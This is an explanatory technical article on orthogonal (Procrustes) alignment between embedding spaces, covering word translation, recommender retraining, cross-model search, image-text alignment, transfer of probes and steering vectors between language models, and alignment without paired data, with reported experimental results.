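The method came to neural networks through work on translation, which began with a linear map that wasn't restricted to rotations. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues fitted such a map between two languages' word vectors, using word pairs from a bilingual dictionary. To translate a new word, they mapped its vector and took the nearest word in the other language.

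Smith and colleagues argued that the map between languages should be orthogonal to be consistent in both directions. If W maps a source vector x into the target language, the similarity between x and a target vector y is y^T Wx. A map V in the opposite direction gives x^T Vy. The two scores agree for every pair of words only if V = W^T. If mapping a word vector to the other language and back should also recover the original vector, then W^T W = I, so W is orthogonal.

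This argument assumes that the similarity score must be the same in both directions. The inverse of any invertible map also returns a word to its starting point, so the case for a rotation needs experimental support too. Smith and colleagues fitted their maps on 5,000 word pairs and tested them on 1,500 others, choosing each translation from 200,000 candidates. The table gives the share of words whose top-ranked candidate was correct.

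| Method | English to Italian | Italian to English |
|---|---|---|
| Free linear map | 33.8% | 24.9% |
| CCA | 36.1% | 31.0% |
| Rotation | 36.9% | 32.2% |
| Rotation with inverted softmax | 41.7% | 37.3% |
| The same, without the weakest directions | 43.1% | 38.0% |

The inverted softmax is a rule for choosing among candidates. It penalises hubs, which are words that are the nearest neighbour of many unrelated words. The rotation itself accounts for only about a third of the total gain over the free map when translating from English to Italian, and for slightly more than half from Italian to English.

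The rotation's advantage was much larger when the pairs were unreliable. When 47,074 shared character strings, such as "DNA", replaced the dictionary, the free linear map translated only 1% of English words correctly, against 40% for the full rotation method. This comparison favours the rotation because the free map lacked the inverted softmax. But a free map with a different correction for hubs reached only 6%, so the way translations were chosen does not explain most of the difference.

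Similar results hold for modern language models. Zhou and colleagues fitted maps in both directions for 36 pairs of their separately trained monolingual models. A rotation retrieved the correct translation of a sentence 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without a map. An affine map and a small neural network had lower squared errors (0.44 and 0.46, against 0.69 for the rotation) but retrieved fewer correct translations. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the angles between sentence vectors, which only the rotation preserves. Minimising squared error may also favour maps that shrink the directions they predict poorly, which makes different sentences harder to tell apart.

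### Keeping film recommendations compatible

Maystre and colleagues tested Procrustes alignment in three practical settings. The first was a film recommender, which gives each user and each film a vector and predicts that the user will like the film if the dot product of their vectors is high. Retraining on recent ratings changes the vectors' orientation, so other software built on the old vectors stops working.

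The researchers trained four versions on overlapping six-month windows of ratings from 2019, each starting a month after the last. Each window had about 600,000 ratings, 6,000 users and 9,000 films, and the vectors had only eight dimensions. They aligned the later versions to the first by rotation and by an unconstrained linear map. They also tried changing the training in three ways, which were starting from the old vectors, penalising movement away from them, and learning an aligning map during training.

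One test took the 5,000 films with the most ratings and used the new version's dot products to find the 100 films most similar to each. It then searched the old vectors with each film's aligned new vector and counted how many of those 100 films the search recovered. The rotation recovered the most. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the free map's lower score, because the map had only 64 numbers to fit and thousands of films to fit them on. However, the test favors methods that preserve the new geometry, since the new version's own dot products define the correct answers.

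In the other test, classifiers trained on the old vectors predicted each film's genres from the new vectors. The rotation again beat the free linear map, but all three changes to the training beat both. They also beat retraining the classifiers on the new vectors, so part of their advantage must come from better vectors, not better alignment. A rotation cannot improve the vectors in that way, but it is much easier to add to an existing system.

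### Mixing models for search

The second setting was text search with one model for the documents and another for the queries. This happens when a company wants to upgrade its query model but no longer has the original documents, or has too many to process again. Maystre and colleagues tried all 49 combinations of seven models on three collections:

| Collection | Queries | Documents |
|---|---|---|
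| HotpotQA-HN | 1,000 | 225,621 |
| FEVER-HN | 1,000 | 163,698 |
| TREC-COVID | 50 | 171,332 |

For each combination, they fitted a rotation on 10,000 documents, padding the narrower vectors with zeros, and applied it to the queries. The score was higher when relevant documents appeared nearer the top of the first ten results. Searches across models failed almost completely without alignment but worked with it. On two of the three collections, switching to a stronger query model could greatly improve the results without any change to the document vectors.

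The rotation consistently beat a free linear map when the query model was stronger than the document model, but the free map sometimes won when the query model was weaker. Maystre and colleagues say the rotation did better because it preserves the stronger model's useful geometry. Similar reasoning may explain the free map's wins, since it reshapes the queries to resemble the document model's vectors, which helps if the document model has the better geometry.

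Performance stopped improving at roughly 10,000 paired texts. The paper's appendix lists models with 312 to 1,024 dimensions, so this is at least about ten texts per dimension. Wider models may need more, because the number of adjustable angles in the rotation grows with the square of the width.

### Closing the gap between images and text

The third setting was search over mixed images and text, using four CLIP-type models, whose image and text vectors lie in separate regions. Earlier work had narrowed the gap between these regions by centring each set of vectors separately.

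Centring makes the two means equal but does not align the directions in which the vectors vary. Maystre and colleagues give a two-dimensional example, with a small number e:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image vectors | (1, −e) | (1, e) |
| Text vectors | (−e, 1) | (e, 1) |
| Image vectors, centred | (0, −e) | (0, e) |
| Text vectors, centred | (−e, 0) | (e, 0) |

After centring, the image vectors are perpendicular to the text vectors. Swapping the two axes, which is an orthogonal transformation, would have matched the original vectors exactly.

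On the four parts of MixBench, a benchmark for mixed search, alignment alone beat the unprocessed vectors for nearly all models. Alignment followed by centring gave the best results overall and consistently beat centring alone. The researchers fitted the rotations and means on separate data, so the results show that the gains carry over to new items.

### Probes and steering vectors need different maps

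Researchers also study language models through single directions in their activations. A probe is a linear readout that detects a concept, such as whether a statement is true. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to change the output, for example to make it more positive. If researchers could carry these directions to another model, they would not have to find them again there.

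Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain why steering vectors and probes need different maps. Let the matrix M map the second model's activations to the first model's, and let N map the first model's activations to the second's. A steering vector is a change in the activations, so M also maps it from the second model to the first. A probe with weights w gives the second model's activation y the score yw. Since y is approximately xN, where x is the first model's activation, the score is about xNw, so the corresponding probe in the first model has weights Nw.

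If a feature is twice as strong in the first model as in the second, its steering vector should be twice as long in the first model, but its probe weight should be half as large. A rotation's inverse is its transpose, so the rules for converting steering vectors and probe weights give the same direction.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, fitting the maps on 12,800 texts unrelated to the concepts. For each carried probe, they measured how much of the target model's own above-chance probing performance it retained. Across 12 combinations of models and concepts, probes carried by ridge regression in the correct direction retained 81% to 91%. The rotation did about as well in ten cases (80% to 95%), but the sentiment probes it carried into Gemma retained only 57% and 76%. Applying the steering rule to probes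 was far worse for Gemma, where they retained at most 17%.

These percentages somewhat overstate how well the probes transfer, because the performance measure changes little near its maximum. Probes carried by ridge regression retained 65% to 79% of the separation between the two groups of texts. Sadeghi and Becker did not try steering with the rotation.

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) also reports that a rotation fitted on 600 unlabelled texts transferred probes better than ridge regression did across 12 pairs of language models. Its title includes the warning that better alignment does not mean better probe transfer. A map can fit most directions well and still miss the one a probe uses.

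### Steering one model with another's vectors

The most detailed steering experiment is by Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they calculated the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many texts. They used these directions, instead of activations, as the rows of X and Y, with one row per word.

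The rotations were fitted on 6,000 words, then tested by steering with the carried vectors of 300 other words that shared no stem with the first group. The test covered 56 combinations of models from different families. It measured how often the intended word became the model's top prediction, and whether the carried vector had the same side effects on about 2,500 other words as the receiving model's own vector. For instance, steering towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor".

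| Vector | Intended word ranked first, middle layers | Side-effect correlation, middle layers | Side-effect correlation, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving model's own | 98.2% | 1 | 1 |
| Carried by ridge regression | 91.7% | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Carried by rotation | 95.5% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Carried by whitened rotation | – | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Carried by rotation fitted on shuffled words | – | 0 or below | 0 or below |

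The rotation was better at producing the intended word, while ridge regression reproduced the side effects more closely. The whitened rotation partially equalises the strengths of the directions in the source model, rotates, and then restores the strengths typical of the receiving model. It reproduces the side effects nearly as closely as ridge regression does, so the plain rotation's main weakness is that it cannot adjust strengths, as in the example at the start of this section.

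Rotations also carried vectors from language models into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Murphy and Brostow showed it two dog photographs side by side and added an "elephant minus dog" vector, carried over by rotation, to one half. In similar tests with different objects, the model reported the new object only in that half 92% of the time, compared with 0% for a rotation fitted on shuffled words.

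Transfer was much weaker between language models and image classifiers that had never processed text. The carried vectors had 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and two-thirds of that effect also applied to related classes. Ridge regression did little better, at 23% to 27%, so the restriction to rotations is not the main reason for the weak transfer.

### Aligning without paired examples

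All of these methods need to know which rows correspond. Without that information, the researcher has to find the matching and the rotation together:

minimise ||X − PYQ|| over all permutation matrices P and orthogonal matrices Q.

This is the Procrustes–Wasserstein problem, in which P reorders the inputs. *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs* (Even, Ganassali and colleagues, 2024) explains why it is harder than either of its parts. If P is known, one singular value decomposition gives Q. If Q is known, finding P is a linear assignment problem, as in permutation matching. When both are unknown, the problem is equivalent to matching two Gram matrices whose rows are in different orders. This is a quadratic assignment problem, which has no known efficient solution in general.

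A natural approach is to alternate between finding the best matching for the current rotation and finding the best rotation for that matching. Neither step can increase the distance, but the process can stop at a poor solution, so the starting point matters. Even and colleagues first solve an easier problem, in which each input can partially match several others, and then alternate. They prove that a single round is enough under certain conditions.

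Even and colleagues also criticise a widely used 2019 method that alternates on small random batches. Batches much smaller than the square root of the number of points probably contain no true pairs. With 200,000 words and 100 drawn from each language, the expected number of true pairs is 0.05. They acknowledge that the method works well in practice, but it has no guarantee.

A perfect fit can still match the wrong points if the cloud is symmetric. In this reference's first example, X contains the points (3, 0) and (−3, 0) for the bright and dark photographs. Reversing the brightness axis leaves the cloud unchanged, so an algorithm could match every bright photograph with a dark one at distance zero. A few known pairs would rule out this mismatch, and even unreliable pairs can be enough, as the shared character strings in the translation experiment show.

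### Checking a transfer

The held-out pairs used to test a map should resemble its intended use. Sadeghi and Becker's ridge maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new texts of the kind used for fitting, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Individual results matter as well as averages. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used learned linear maps to carry vectors that change a model's output language, and the transfer worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

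Several comparisons help to interpret the result:

- **A free linear map**, preferably ridge regression, shows how much the restriction to rotations costs or helps.
- **A random rotation** shows what happens when lengths and angles are preserved but the two models are not aligned.
- **A rotation fitted on shuffled pairs** shows the level expected by chance.
- **The receiving model's own vector** shows the best result that one could reasonably expect.

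Steering experiments also need a random direction as a control, because any push can change the output. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying they did not know the answer. On questions where the models' wrong answers were inconsistent, this raised the rate of such replies by 18 to 44 percentage points, while a random direction with the same effect on unrelated text raised it by 1 to 9. The comparison between methods can also depend on the strength of the push. In Qwen3-VL, ridge regression beat the rotation 85% to 72% when both used the same strength, but the rotation led 87% to 84% when the strength was chosen for each method on separate examples.

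Successful transfer does not prove that two models compute in the same way. In Murphy and Brostow's experiment, a linear map between the models' output word vectors, which involve none of the intermediate layers, gave a side-effect correlation of 0.68. Much of the agreement could therefore come from the models representing word meanings similarly at the output. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that maps trained to produce the right outputs can exploit quirks of the receiving model. A Procrustes rotation is less prone to this because it is fitted to activations, but a test that checks only the output can still miss differences in how the model reaches it.

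Sadeghi and Becker found a clear example of this with ridge maps. Sentiment vectors carried into Gemma from the other two models had about 70% of the effect of Gemma's own vector, even though they were nearly orthogonal to it, with cosines of −0.17 and −0.02.
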